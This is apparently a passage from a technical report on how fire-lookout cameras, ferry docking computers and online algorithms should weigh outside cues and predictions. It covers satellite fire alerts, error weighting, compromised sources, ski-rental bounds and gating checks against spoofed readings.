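| 2,000 m | 12% | 39% |

The chance of catching the fire in the first view depends only on the ratio of *R* to σ, so a view whose radius is twice σ catches it 86% of the time. If the camera starts a full scan whenever the first look fails, and recognises the fire once it is in view, the average search takes about 10 seconds at σ = 500 metres and 38 seconds at σ = 1,000 metres.

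Real satellite cues fall in this range. *Generative Algorithms for Wildfire Progression Reconstruction from Multi-Modal Satellite Active Fire Measurements* (2025) gives the resolution of the standard fire product from America's GOES weather satellites as 2 to 4 kilometres. If a fire is equally likely to be anywhere in a square pixel, σ is the pixel's side divided by √12, or about 580 to 1,150 metres. CIMSS's *Wildfire Notification Report* (2026), on a possible fire in San Diego County on 15 June 2026, lists a pixel area of 5.60 square kilometres. For that pixel, σ is about 680 metres, and the formula gives a 66% chance that a one-kilometre view contains the fire. The formula's bell curve makes this estimate a little too high. If the fire is equally likely to be anywhere in the pixel, the chance is the area of the view divided by the area of the pixel, which is 56%.

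One of 60 equal views spans six degrees, which covers a width of about two kilometres at a distance of 19 kilometres but only about 520 metres at 5 kilometres. With σ at 500 metres, the chance that the nearer fire is in view is 13%, so a camera should zoom out when the reported fire is close. The formula understates the chance for a camera that looks out horizontally from a tower, because a fire somewhat nearer or farther than reported may still be in the picture. If only sideways errors count, the 86% and 39% in the table become 95% and 68%.

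### What makes the error larger

Delay increases σ because the fire keeps moving after the satellite observes it. In the San Diego case, the satellite observed the hot spot at about 20:02:25 and the notification came out at 20:06:03, more than three and a half minutes later. In that time, a grass-fire front advancing at two metres a second would cover about 440 metres. If the software has wind data, it can aim ahead of the reported position, and the delay then adds only the forecast error to σ.

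Some services are much slower. *Securing Heterogeneous Network (HetNet) Communications for Wildfire Management* (2025) puts the delay for hotspots from FIRMS, NASA's fire-mapping service, at up to three hours. Their positions can be more precise, since Esri, a mapping company, gives a pixel size of 375 metres for one of the instruments, which corresponds to a σ of about 110 metres at the moment of observation. But a fast fire may be far outside the view by the time the cue arrives. Designers often have to choose between a fresh cue and a precise one. Callaway (2026) explains in *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control* that high-orbit satellites watch one region continuously but miss small fires, while low-orbit satellites can detect those fires but pass only three or four times a day. The Earth Fire Alliance, a non-profit, plans more than 50 low-orbit satellites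 to narrow the gap, and launched the first three fully functional ones in July 2026.

Clock errors have a similar effect. If the satellite and camera clocks differ by a minute, software that aims ahead of a fire moving at two metres a second will miss by a further 120 metres. For a slow fire, the clock error hardly affects the aim, but it may make a fresh cue look too old to use.

Misaligned coordinates can do more harm. If the wind has twisted a camera's mount by one degree, the camera will miss by 350 metres at 20 kilometres and by more than a kilometre at 62 kilometres, the longest detection that *AI Camera Technology for Bushfire Detection* (Lawson, 2024) reports for an Australian network. Ignoring the height of the ground also causes errors. The satellite viewed the San Diego hot spot at 44 degrees from the vertical, so software that treated the ground there as sea level would misplace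 a fire on a 1,000-metre ridge by almost a kilometre.

Independent errors combine as squares. A satellite error of 500 metres, 300 metres from movement and 350 metres from the camera's heading give

σ = √(500² + 300² + 350²) ≈ 680 metres

This lowers the chance of a one-kilometre view containing the fire from 86% to 66%. The calculation assumes that the heading error differs from cue to cue, but a twisted mount shifts every cue the same way. A constant offset of one kilometre, added to a random error of σ = 500 metres, would lower the chance to 40%. An engineer can find and remove such an offset by pointing the camera at a landmark at a known position.

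When σ is large compared with the view, the camera can zoom out. At σ = 1,000 metres, doubling the radius of the view raises the chance that it contains the fire from 39% to 86%, but a smoke plume covers a quarter as many pixels and the classifier may miss it. The camera can instead keep its zoom and check neighbouring views. It should drop the cue if that search would take as long as its ordinary scan, since the cue then saves no time. A cue without a time stamp is hard to use because the software cannot estimate how far the fire may have moved.

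### When cues arrive too fast

The load on a camera is the rate at which cues arrive multiplied by the time each check takes. If each check takes 10 seconds, five cues a minute require 50 seconds of checking per minute, a load of 83%. Eight cues a minute would require 80 seconds, a load of 133%.

At 83% load the camera keeps up, but it has only ten seconds a minute left for its own scan, so a sweep that took two minutes takes twelve. Cues also wait when several arrive close together. If they arrive at random, the average wait is 25 seconds. At 133% the backlog grows by two cues a minute. After half an hour, 60 cues are waiting, and a genuine report joining the queue waits ten minutes. During that time the fire moves and σ grows, so the camera has to search more widely, which adds to the load.

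An attacker who can send plausible cues, but cannot alter the camera or its classifier, can still keep the camera busy. One convincing false cue occupies it for ten seconds, and eight weak ones a minute occupy it completely, even if the classifier rejects them all.

Bad weather can have the same effect. Brooks (2019), in *Emerging UAS and Counter-UAS Technologies*, shows a drone-detection radar listing 111 targets in slight rain. A camera that spent ten seconds on each would need more than 18 minutes. Correct cues can also be a problem. Lawson's network of 15 cameras produced 97 alerts from December 2023 to March 2024, and then 1,608 between 21 March and 30 April, almost all for planned burns, which made it difficult to pick out unplanned fires. The limit was the attention of the people reading the alerts, since 39 a day would barely have loaded the cameras.

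A designer can cap the time the camera spends on cues so that a flood of them doesn't stop the scan. If half the camera's time is reserved for scanning, a sweep takes four minutes no matter how many reports arrive. But the camera can then check only three cues a minute, so a genuine one may go unchecked. Merging reports from the same satellite pixel and discarding those that are too old both shorten the queue. Checking cues in two steps also reduces the load. If a two-second glance settles six of every eight cues and the other two need ten more seconds each, checking eight cues a minute would need 60% of the camera's time instead of 133%.

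### Keeping the confirmation independent

A camera is a useful check on a satellite because the two make different mistakes. Factories and solar farms can trigger a satellite's heat detectors, but a hot factory roof seldom looks like smoke to a camera. Cameras have trouble with things that do look like smoke, and *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025) attributes many of SmokeyNet's false positives to clouds and haze. The camera company Pano AI told KBIA that its system once mistook a snow blower for a fire (*AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West*, 2026). A snow blower is not hot enough for a satellite to detect.

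Suppose 10% of cues are real, and the classifier catches 95% of real fires but wrongly detects smoke in 5% of the other cases. In 1,000 cues, it confirms 95 of the 100 real fires and 45 of the 900 false reports, so a confirmed cue is real 68% of the time. If the classifier instead becomes more lenient whenever there is a cue, catching 98% of real fires but also accepting 20% of false reports, it confirms 98 real fires and 180 false reports, and a confirmed cue is real only 35% of the time.

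| Classifier | Real fires confirmed | False cues confirmed | Confirmed cues that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the image alone | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% |
| More lenient because of the cue | 98 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 35% |

The 10% chance that a cued view contains a fire already takes the cue into account, so lowering the classifier's standard because of the cue counts the same evidence twice. If only one view in 10,000 contained a fire without any cue, about 0.2% of the same classifier's alarms would be real, compared with 68% with the cue. A designer may still prefer the lenient setting because missing a fire is so harmful. It catches three more fires but raises 135 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing a fire is more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm. The system should then report a 35% chance that each alarm is real, rather than 68%.

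A cue can make a system more lenient about what it accepts as smoke, even if no one intended this. If designers feed the satellite report into the classifier along with the image, much as Baldota and colleagues did with weather data, the network may learn to treat the report itself as a sign of smoke. If a camera stays on a cued view and accepts smoke in any one of four frames, its false-alarm rate can rise from 5% for a single frame to about 19% for the four, assuming the errors in the frames are independent. A person who knows that a satellite has reported a fire may also be quicker to see smoke in a patch of haze.

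Checking a cue against the data that produced it gives even less protection. *Fire Weather Testbed Evaluations #002–004* (Baring, Hatchett and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long NOAA exercise in which nine meteorologists and fire managers worked through seven simulated outbreaks. Before passing on a satellite alert, the meteorologists typically compared it with infrared images from the satellites. This could expose a mistake by the detection software, but not a false alarm caused by a hot factory, which would also look hot in the images. T&D World's *PG&E introduces wildfire monitoring using satellite technology* reports high confidence when two satellites detect the same fire. A second satellite is a better check because a reflection of the sun that reaches one may miss the other, but it is not fully independent, since both would detect the factory.

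These figures assume that the fire is in view. At σ = 1,000 metres and a one-kilometre view, the strict classifier would confirm only about 40 of the 100 real fires, because the camera would often be pointed at the wrong hillside. A rejection would then lower the chance of a real fire only from 10% to between 6% and 7%, compared with about 2% at σ = 500 metres. The system should record such a cue as "not found" rather than "false", and search again with a wider view if it has time.

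### What trials have measured

Little published evidence shows how much a cue improves a camera's results. DHS reports a government test of a rotating radar combined with a camera that can turn automatically to the radar's reports. Out of 112 opportunities to detect a drone, the radar detected 67 (60%) and the camera 57 (51%). The radar tracked drones for 17% of the observed time and the camera for 7.2%, with position errors of 15 and 16 metres. If every camera detection followed a radar report, the camera found 85% of what the radar had found, but lost it sooner. DHS published no result for the same camera searching without the radar, so the test does not show how much the cue helped.

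*Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) describes the best independent trial of fire cameras, which tested them mostly without cues. The researchers lit six research fires in forest fuels in New South Wales and compared a trained observer in a tower with two automatic camera systems. The observer saw all six fires, one system reported one, and the other reported none. On six other fires that did not spread, the observer and both systems each reported three. Fire agencies in the trial used the cameras mainly to cross-check alerts from elsewhere, which is cueing by hand, but only one wildfire broke out, so the benefit could not be measured.

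Cal Fire, California's firefighting agency, told KBIA that its camera network detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them. Premier of South Australia (2026) counts 25 unplanned fires detected by a smaller network in 2023–24 and 50 in 2024–25. These totals leave out missed fires and do not separate cued from uncued detections. Lawson gives a more useful count for the main part of one season, when 54 of 97 alerts were for confirmed fires, even though a person had checked each alert before it went out. He also describes one case of cueing, in January 2024, when a forestry worker reported a burning haystack and the fire was confirmed using the camera's zoom.

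For some products, the only evidence is the vendor's claims. AEM's *SmartGT automated guard tours for wildfire monitoring* advertises software that adds the locations of lightning strikes to a camera's tour, so that a reviewer soon sees pictures of each site. This is sensible because lightning starts many fires, but the advertisement includes no trial data. Brooks, whose laboratory tested drone-detection systems for the US government, found that most vendors had not measured their false-positive rates and those rates were high for most systems.

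## Setting how much weight an outside source gets

A lookout camera can check a satellite's report before anyone acts on it, but a ferry's docking computer often has no way to check the distance it gets from a shore station. It has that distance and one from its own sensor, and it needs a single number immediately. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance how much weight to give each reading. They can use each source's stated accuracy, add an allowance for the chance that someone is lying, or choose a rule that limits the harm however wrong the source is.

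### Weighting by stated accuracy

Suppose the ferry's own sensor has an error of 10 metres and the shore station an error of 2 metres, both standard deviations. (All the ferry, fire and ski figures here are illustrative.) If both readings are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weight for each reading is proportional to one over its squared error:

weight of the station = (1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/10²) = 0.25 / 0.26 ≈ 96%

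The combined error is √(1/0.26), or about 1.96 metres. If the ferry's sensor reads 120 metres and the station reports 100, the computer uses 100.8. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting because each reading is weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking moving objects, repeats this step with every new reading.

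When the stated errors are correct, no other weights give a smaller error. The arithmetic is also simple, and a third source adds only one more term. But the ferry's own sensor reduces the error only from 2 metres to 1.96, so someone trying to cut costs might reasonably question whether the ferry needs it.

When the stated errors are wrong, the computer's estimate can be much less accurate than it reports. Suppose a surveying mistake shifts every reading from the station by 10 metres. The computer passes 96% of that shift into its estimate, and its typical error rises to about 9.8 metres, almost as much as the ferry's sensor makes alone. It still reports an error of 1.96 metres. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) describes estimation as inferring a system's state from measurements, using one model of how the state changes and another of how it produces the readings. The fault here is in the second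 model, which has no term for a shift.

Designers who know the size and direction of a bias can subtract it. More often they know only that shifts of about 10 metres occur. They can then count the shift as part of the station's error, which raises the error variance from 4 to 104. The station's weight falls to 49%, and the typical error with the bias present is 7.1 metres.

| Weight on the station | Typical error with no bias | With a 10 m bias | With a 20 m bias |
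|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 49% | 5.2 m | 7.1 m | 11.1 m |
| 96% | 2.0 m | 9.8 m | 19.3 m |

When the station's reading has no bias, the lower weight raises the error from 2.0 to 5.2 metres. The lower weight also gives only limited protection against large errors. If a spoofer adds a kilometre to the reading, the estimate still moves by 490 metres, compared with 960 at the higher weight. A test that rejects implausible cues would catch an error that large, but might miss one of 20 metres.

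Engineers can check the stated errors while the system runs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, recommends comparing the actual disagreement between readings with the disagreement expected from the stated errors. For the ferry, the squared difference between the two distances should average 104 square metres. With a 10-metre bias it averages 204, and a few dozen independent comparisons would usually reveal the increase. The comparison doesn't show which reading is wrong, and it can't show in advance that an attacker will take over a source.

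### Allowing for a source that lies

An error figure describes how accurate a source is when nobody is falsifying its reports. If an attacker may control the source, designers also need the probability that its reports are unrelated to the truth.

An outside source might report whether a hillside is burning, with the same error rates as the lookout camera that judges its images alone. It answers "yes" for 95% of fires and for 5% of the other hillsides. If one hillside in ten is burning, a "yes" means a 68% chance of fire.

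Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker controls the source and makes it return "yes" every time. Out of 1,000 cases, the attacker does not control the source in 800, which gives 76 correct "yes" answers and 36 false alarms. The other 200 cases give 20 correct "yes" answers and 180 false alarms. A "yes" is then right in 96 cases out of 312, or 31%.

| Chance that an attacker controls the source | Chance of fire after a "yes" |
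|---|---|
| 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Designers can use this calculation to decide where to spend money. If the source never missed a fire or raised a false alarm when honest, a "yes" would still mean only a 36% chance of fire. Halving the chance that an adversary controls the source, to 10%, would instead raise the figure to 42%. Securing the source therefore helps more than improving its sensor, which designers could not learn from the stated accuracy alone.

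The same model updates how much the system should trust the source. After one "yes", the chance that an attacker controls the source rises from 20% to 64%, because honest sources seldom answer "yes". After a "yes" about each of two unrelated hillsides, the chance of an attacker reaches 93%, and the chance that a given hillside is burning drops to 14%.

The model's weakness is its assumption that an attacker never says "no", which means a single "no" proves the source honest. A real attacker could build up a good record by saying "no" whenever nothing was at stake. One who wanted a fire to burn unnoticed would say "no" during the fire. If a source the attacker controls always gives the opposite of the truth, the chance of fire after a "yes" is 26% instead of 31%.

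Designers also rarely have data for the 20%. It can help to work backwards to the probability at which the decision would change. If a fire agency sends a crew whenever a fire is more likely than not, its decision changes when the chance of control passes about 6%. The agency then only needs to judge whether that chance is above or below 6%.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decision rules that use fallible predictions, describes work on a similar model. Each prediction is right with at least a certain probability, independently of the others, and can otherwise be anything. This model suits a source that makes occasional wild mistakes, but it fits a compromised source poorly because an attacker can make all the wrong answers arrive together.

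### Counting one source twice

Both methods give wrong results when two sources share an origin. Suppose two fire apps report a fire on the same hillside. If each is an independent source of the kind above, the chance of fire is 98%. If both display the same satellite's hotspot, the chance is still 68%.

Treating measurements that share an error as independent makes the combined estimate look more certain than it is. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, two estimates, each with a reported variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent reduces the variance to 0.5. But if both contain the same error, the second estimate adds no information and the variance should stay at 1.

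Errors can be shared in less visible ways. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists measurement streams that reuse the same map, and streams that already contain one another's measurements. An airliner's computer counts GPS twice if it treats a hybrid inertial system, which already uses GPS, as separate evidence for the GPS position. Passing estimates back and forth has the same effect. Suppose two survey boats each independently locate a buoy to within 10 metres, then swap estimates and average them, which reduces the error to 7.1 metres. If they swap the averages and treat them as fresh evidence, the calculated error falls to 5 metres, and to 3.5 metres after another swap, but the actual error is still 7.1 metres.

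When engineers know how strongly the errors are related, they can include this in the calculation. When they don't, they can use *covariance intersection*, which combines estimates without assuming that their errors are independent. For a single quantity, it replaces the usual sum with

1/σ² = ω/σ_A² + (1 − ω)/σ_B²

where σ_A and σ_B are the stated errors and ω (omega) is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer or the software chooses to make σ small. Inverse-variance weighting adds both terms in full. Here their shares add up to one, so two estimates with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 1 whatever ω is.

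When covariance intersection combines two estimates of a single quantity, the best choice is to use the more accurate source and ignore the other. The method is more useful when each source is more accurate on a different quantity. Suppose one source locates a ferry to 2 metres east–west and 10 metres north–south, and another does the reverse. If their errors were independent, the combined error would be 1.96 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection with ω at one half gives a more cautious 2.8 metres in each, which is still much smaller than the 10-metre error that each source has in one direction.

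Covariance intersection is cautious only about how the errors are related. It still accepts each stated error as correct. For the ferry's two distances, it would use the shore station alone, so a 10-metre bias in the station's distance would produce a typical error of 10.2 metres, which is worse than ignoring the station.

Where the network allows it, a better remedy is to share something closer to raw data than a finished estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests exchanging only the difference between each new measurement and what the sender expected, since these differences are closer to independent. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, consider the theory mature for cases where engineers know nothing about how the errors are related. Cases of partial knowledge, such as two sources known to share some noise, are still being actively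 researched. These cases are probably more common in practice, because an inventory of sources often shows that two of them share an origin without showing how much of their error comes from it.

### Limiting the worst case

When designers can't reliably estimate a source's error or the chance that it is deliberately false, they can use rules from the field of algorithms with predictions, which need neither estimate. A decision is evaluated by its cost divided by the cost of the best decision in hindsight. *Consistency* is the highest this ratio can be when the advice is perfect. *Worst-case robustness* is the highest it can be when the advice is arbitrarily bad. *Smoothness* describes how the guarantee worsens as the error in the advice grows.

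The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. Without a forecast, her best fixed plan is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, which ensures that she never pays more than twice what she would have paid with hindsight. A ferry that has lost its shore signal has a similar choice. It can wait for the signal, which adds to the delay every minute, or divert to another dock, which adds ten minutes once.

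Now the skier gets a forecast of how many days she will ski. If she follows it blindly, she buys at once when it says ten days or more and otherwise rents throughout. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if it says five days and she skis for 200, she pays 200 instead of 10, and a longer season would make the ratio even higher.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, proposed a compromise with a trust parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least the purchase price *b*, the skier buys on day λ*b*, rounded up. If the forecast is lower, she buys on day *b*/λ, also rounded up. With a price of 10 and λ at 0.5, she buys on day 5 if the forecast is at least 10 and on day 20 if it is lower.

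| Days skied | Best cost in hindsight | No forecast (buys on day 10) | Forecast of 10 or more (buys on day 5) | Forecast below 10 (buys on day 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 29 |
| 200 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 29 |

Kumar and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most 1 + λ when the forecast is right and 1 + 1/λ when it is arbitrary. Here those bounds are 1.5 and 3, compared with 2 without a forecast. The actual worst cases are slightly lower, at 1.4 and 2.9. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. At λ = 0.1 the bounds are 1.1 and 11. At λ = 1 the plan is the same as the one without a forecast, and both bounds are 2.

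The advantage of this rule is that it assumes nothing about the forecast. The skier's bound is 3 whether the forecast comes from a broken weather model, a careless clerk or a ski shop that profits from sales.

### The price of protection

The skier can't have a better bound in both situations. To come within 1.4 times the best cost when a long forecast is right, she has to buy by day 5. An attacker can then give her a long forecast for a season that ends on the day she buys. If that is day 5, she has paid 14 for five days' skiing, 2.8 times the best cost of 5, and buying earlier makes the ratio worse. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) proves that no fixed plan avoids this, however detailed the advice. The paper's rule reaches both limits exactly, and differs from Kumar and colleagues' rule only after a short forecast, when it has the skier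 buy on day 10 instead of day 20.

Wei and Zhang (2020) give the general form of the limit in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*. When the purchase price is large, any fixed plan with a consistency of 1 + λ has a worst-case ratio of at least 1 + 1/λ. They also prove a limit for plans that choose the buying day at random. With a worst-case ratio of 3, a random plan can't have a consistency below about 1.22, which is still much better than a fixed plan's 1.5. The guarantee for random plans applies to the average cost and assumes that the attacker can't see which day the skier has drawn.

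The risk of trusting advice also depends on the task. Wei and Zhang studied a processor that has to run two jobs of unknown length, with a forecast of each length. In that task, a rule that performs perfectly when the forecasts are right can still keep its worst-case ratio to 2. In ski rental, a rule that performs perfectly when the forecast is right has no limit on its worst-case ratio.

A worst-case guarantee can also be a poor guide to average cost. Suppose half of all seasons last 5 days and half last 200, and the forecast is equally reliable for both. Ignoring the forecast is cheapest if it is right less than 79% of the time. Between 79% and 98%, the rule with days 5 and 20 is cheapest, and above 98%, trusting the forecast blindly is cheapest. But if the long seasons last 30 days instead of 200, blind trust costs less than the rule with days 5 and 20 at every level of reliability, and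 less than ignoring the forecast when reliability is above 64%. Designers may not want the protection if they have measured how their source's reliability compares with the break-even point and know that no single error can be ruinous.

### Small errors

Most real forecasts are slightly wrong, and a rule with the best possible bounds for both perfect and arbitrary forecasts can still do badly on them. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call a rule *brittle* if an arbitrarily small forecast error can cause its worst-case performance.

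One of their examples is a search along a straight line. Suppose a rescuer is looking for a stranded car on a long road and doesn't know which way it lies. Without advice, the best fixed plan is to search in alternate directions, doubling the distance each time, and he travels at most nine times the distance to the car. With a forecast of the car's position, he can choose his turning points so that one leg ends at the predicted spot. If the car is there, 1,000 metres away, he travels about 3,000 metres. The worst case is still nine times the distance, so following the forecast seems to have no downside.

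But if the forecast is 990 metres, the rescuer turns round ten metres short of the car, searches nearly two kilometres of road on the other side and comes back. He travels about 8,900 metres because of a 1% error. To avoid this, Benomar and Perchet have him overshoot the forecast by a random amount. At one setting, the average journey is at most about 4,000 metres with a perfect forecast and 4,240 metres with the 1% error, and the overall limit of nine times the distance still holds. This method gives up some of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but the rescuer was unlikely to get one.

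After a short forecast, the skier's choice between buying on day 10 and day 20 also affects how much a small forecast error costs her. Suppose the forecast is 9 days and she skis for 12. She pays 19 if she buys on day 10, but only 12 if she planned to wait until day 20. If she skis for 200 days, waiting costs her 29 instead of 19. Benomar and Perchet showed that, if skiing time is continuous, every buying time from 10 to 20 has the same guarantees of 1.5 and 3. Later times tolerate small errors better, but choosing the time that tolerates them best raises the average cost in their model, where the forecast indicates the right decision with a fixed probability.

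Brittleness can be avoided in some tasks but not in others. In one-max search, a seller sees prices one at a time and must accept one as it appears, knowing only a forecast of the highest. If the forecast is slightly too high and she holds out for it, she may end up with the lowest price. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) presents rules that have the best possible pair of bounds and still degrade gradually as the forecast error grows. In the related task of selling a holding bit by bit, Benomar and Perchet cite a proof that every rule with the best possible pair of bounds is brittle.

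When several rules have the same bounds, designers need another way to choose among them. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, suggest setting a worst-case limit first and then comparing the rules' average loss over a share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. The more the user fears a bad result, the smaller the share. Including all outcomes gives the ordinary average, while shrinking the share towards zero leaves only the worst case. This makes the designer's attitude to risk explicit, but it requires a probability distribution for the quantity being forecast.

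### Forecasts that come with probabilities

Many outside sources could supply such a distribution. A weather service, for example, can say that a short season is likely and a long one possible, which a single predicted length would leave out. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give an example in which skis cost 3 to buy and the skier has an 80% chance of skiing for one day and a 20% chance of skiing for five. Buying at once costs 3, and renting throughout costs 1.8 on average. Renting on the first day and buying on the second, if there is one, costs 1.6 on average. A rule that chooses only between buying at once and never buying would miss this option.

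Since the probabilities may be wrong or maliciously chosen, Kim and Fan limit how far the skier can follow them. She works out the best buying day for the forecast. If that day falls outside the range from λ*b* to *b*/λ, she moves it to the nearest day inside. With a price *b* of 10 and λ at 0.5, she always buys between day 5 and day 20, and the worst-case ratio is at most 2.9. In tests on artificial distributions, the method improved consistency by roughly 5% to 20% over adapted versions of the older rule, with the same robustness guarantee. Kim and Fan did not test it on forecasts from a real source.

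Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, limit the extra cost as an amount of money rather than as a ratio. Under their rule, it grows no faster than √*b* when the forecast distribution is exact, and no faster than *b* log *b* however wrong the forecast is. Unlike earlier work, their rule does not require knowing in advance how wrong the forecast could be. Kim and Fan point out that Cui and Dinitz assume the season's length comes from some true distribution, whereas their own worst-case limit holds for any season an opponent might choose.

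The ferry's designers could borrow the idea of a limited range by keeping the 96% weight but never letting the station move the estimate more than 20 metres from the ferry's own reading. Without spoofing, the limit would apply only about 4% of the time, so it would reduce accuracy only slightly. A spoofed reading that was off by a kilometre would then cause a typical error of about 22 metres instead of 960. This protection depends on the ferry having a usable sensor of its own.

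### Where the guarantees stop

Worst-case bounds of this kind require a fallback plan that works without the outside source. Kumar and colleagues can guarantee a ratio of 3 because a skier with no forecast already has a plan with a ratio of 2. A ferry that can't dock in fog without the shore station has no such plan, and no choice of λ will create one. The bound is also useful only where people can accept a multiple of the best achievable result. Paying three times the minimum for skis is annoying, but an operator can't accept three times the lowest achievable number of collisions.

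Zhao and colleagues describe several further limits. The designer has to fix the trust parameter before knowing how wrong the advice is. A system that adjusts its trust as it runs needs some sign of the error that it can observe in time, and a separate proof. A system that follows the advice most of the time and ignores it at random can still do unlimited harm, because nothing bounds the damage when it follows bad advice. Guarantees for separate components don't by themselves guarantee the performance of the whole system. If a route planner feeds a scheduler, for example, the scheduler may do nearly as well as possible with the route it receives, even though that route is terrible.

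Free text causes a more basic problem, because the theory needs a defined set of possible predictions and a measure of how wrong each one is. A forecast of 9 days for a 12-day season is wrong by three days. But if a web page says that a ticket is refundable and it isn't, the page may differ from the truth by a single word, and no standard measure captures how serious the error is. According to Zhao and colleagues, the theory gives no guarantee of consistency or robustness for a language model's free-form output without a new model and proof. The designer also can't simply set λ from the language model's confidence, because the probability it assigns to a sentence isn't necessarily the probability that the sentence is true.

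A guarantee can still hold when the source is text, if the system reduces the text to an input the guarantee covers. Suppose a language model reads a weather bulletin and returns only a number of days, which the skier uses in Kumar and colleagues' rule. Her worst-case ratio of 3 still holds, even if the model misreads the bulletin or an attacker wrote it, because that bound applies to any number. The ratio of 1.5 holds only when the number is right. A chatbot that repeats the bulletin's advice in its own words has no such guarantee, so its designers have to measure how often false text misleads it.

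## Checking a cue before acting on it

The ferry's docking computer gives the shore station's distance a weight of 96%, so almost all of any error in that distance carries into its estimate. The computer can test each reading before using it and discard any that fail. It can check who sent the reading, how old it is, whether the distance is physically possible, and whether it agrees with the ferry's own sensor and with other outside sources, but each of these checks lets some false readings through.

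### Who sent it

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. According to Undark's *GPS Is Vulnerable. New Technology May Be Required*, some lorry drivers use GPS interference equipment to make it look as if they delivered their cargo on time. If a haulage firm made its lorries sign their position reports, a lorry with a receiver that was fed false signals would still send a false position with a valid signature.

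A signature at least stops impostors, but many sources don't offer one. Ships, for example, broadcast their identity and position over the unsecured Automatic Identification System (AIS). *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) describes faking AIS messages as one of the most straightforward attacks to develop.

Civil satellite navigation is only beginning to get signal authentication. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes OSNMA, which is in operation on Europe's Galileo satellites, and Chimera, a protocol for GPS. But the vast majority of self-driving vehicles have older receivers that can't process either. Undark puts the cost of modernising GPS at $22 billion or more. The modernisation gives military users better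 encryption and gives civilians more kinds of signal and higher power, which mainly helps against jamming.

Civil satellite navigation signals would remain open to replay attacks even with cryptographic authentication, as Shen, Won and colleagues pointed out in *Drift with Devil* (2020). A receiver works out its position from the time each signal took to arrive, but a signature covers only what the satellite sent. Someone who records genuine signals and re-sends them changes the arrival times without invalidating any signature.

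### How old it is, and whether it is possible

The ferry approaches its dock at about 8 metres a second. If its computer can tolerate a 17-metre error from delay, it should discard any distance more than two seconds old. The time stamp has to show when the distance was measured, because a station that puts a new time on an old measurement makes it look fresh. The signature should cover the stamp too, so that nobody can re-send yesterday's distance with today's time. The check fails if the ferry's own clock is wrong, which is a real risk where the clock is set by GPS. It also can't catch a false distance that arrives promptly.

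A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. A ferry can't move 400 metres in a second, so the computer can reject a distance reading that implies it did. But a false track passes the check if it is physically possible. Aldeen and colleagues point out that a false satellite-navigation track can be smooth and follow real roads while showing a left turn when the car is turning right. Strict limits can also reject true reports of rare events. A weather office that discarded every wind speed above the previous record would discard the first measurements of a record storm.

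### The gate

The usual way to compare a cue with local sensors is a *gate*, a test that rejects a cue lying too far from what the system expects. The permitted distance depends on the errors of both readings. For the ferry's sensor and the station, with errors of 10 and 2 metres, the squared difference between honest distances averages 10² + 2² = 104. The gate divides the squared disagreement *d*² by this figure and accepts the reading if

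*d*² / 104 ≤ 6.63

When errors follow a bell curve, 99% of honest readings score below 6.63. Statisticians call this a chi-squared test.

Suppose the ferry's sensor is exactly right. A station distance that is false by 50 metres scores 2,500/104, or 24, and the gate rejects it. One that is false by 20 metres scores 3.8, passes, and moves the estimate by 19 metres. The gate accepts distances that are false by up to √(6.63 × 104), or about 26 metres. In practice, both readings also contain random errors, so the gate rejects a distance that is false by 50 metres 99% of the time, but one that is false by 20 metres only 27% of the time.

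Lowering the limit tightens the gate but also makes it reject more genuine readings. The table assumes one reading per second.

| Limit | Honest readings rejected | Honest rejections per hour | Largest falsehood that passes | Share of 20 m falsehoods rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.83 | 0.1% | 4 | 34 m | 9% |
| 6.63 | 1% | 36 | 26 m | 27% |
| 3.84 | 5% | 180 | 20 m | 50% |
| 2.71 | 10% | 360 | 17 m | 62% |

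Shen and colleagues give 3.84 as the usual limit in navigation software. Compared with 6.63, it cuts only six metres from the largest false offset that can pass, and it rejects five times as many genuine readings. The ferry's own sensor contributes 100 of the 104 in the formula, so a large disagreement with a genuine reading is nearly always due to that sensor's error. When the gate rejects a genuine reading, the sensor is typically wrong by 25 metres or more, and the ferry loses the reading that would have corrected the error.

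### Slow drift

Many navigation systems check a new cue against a prediction rather than a fresh local reading. They make this prediction by taking their last combined estimate and adding the movement since then, so any error in that estimate carries over into the prediction.

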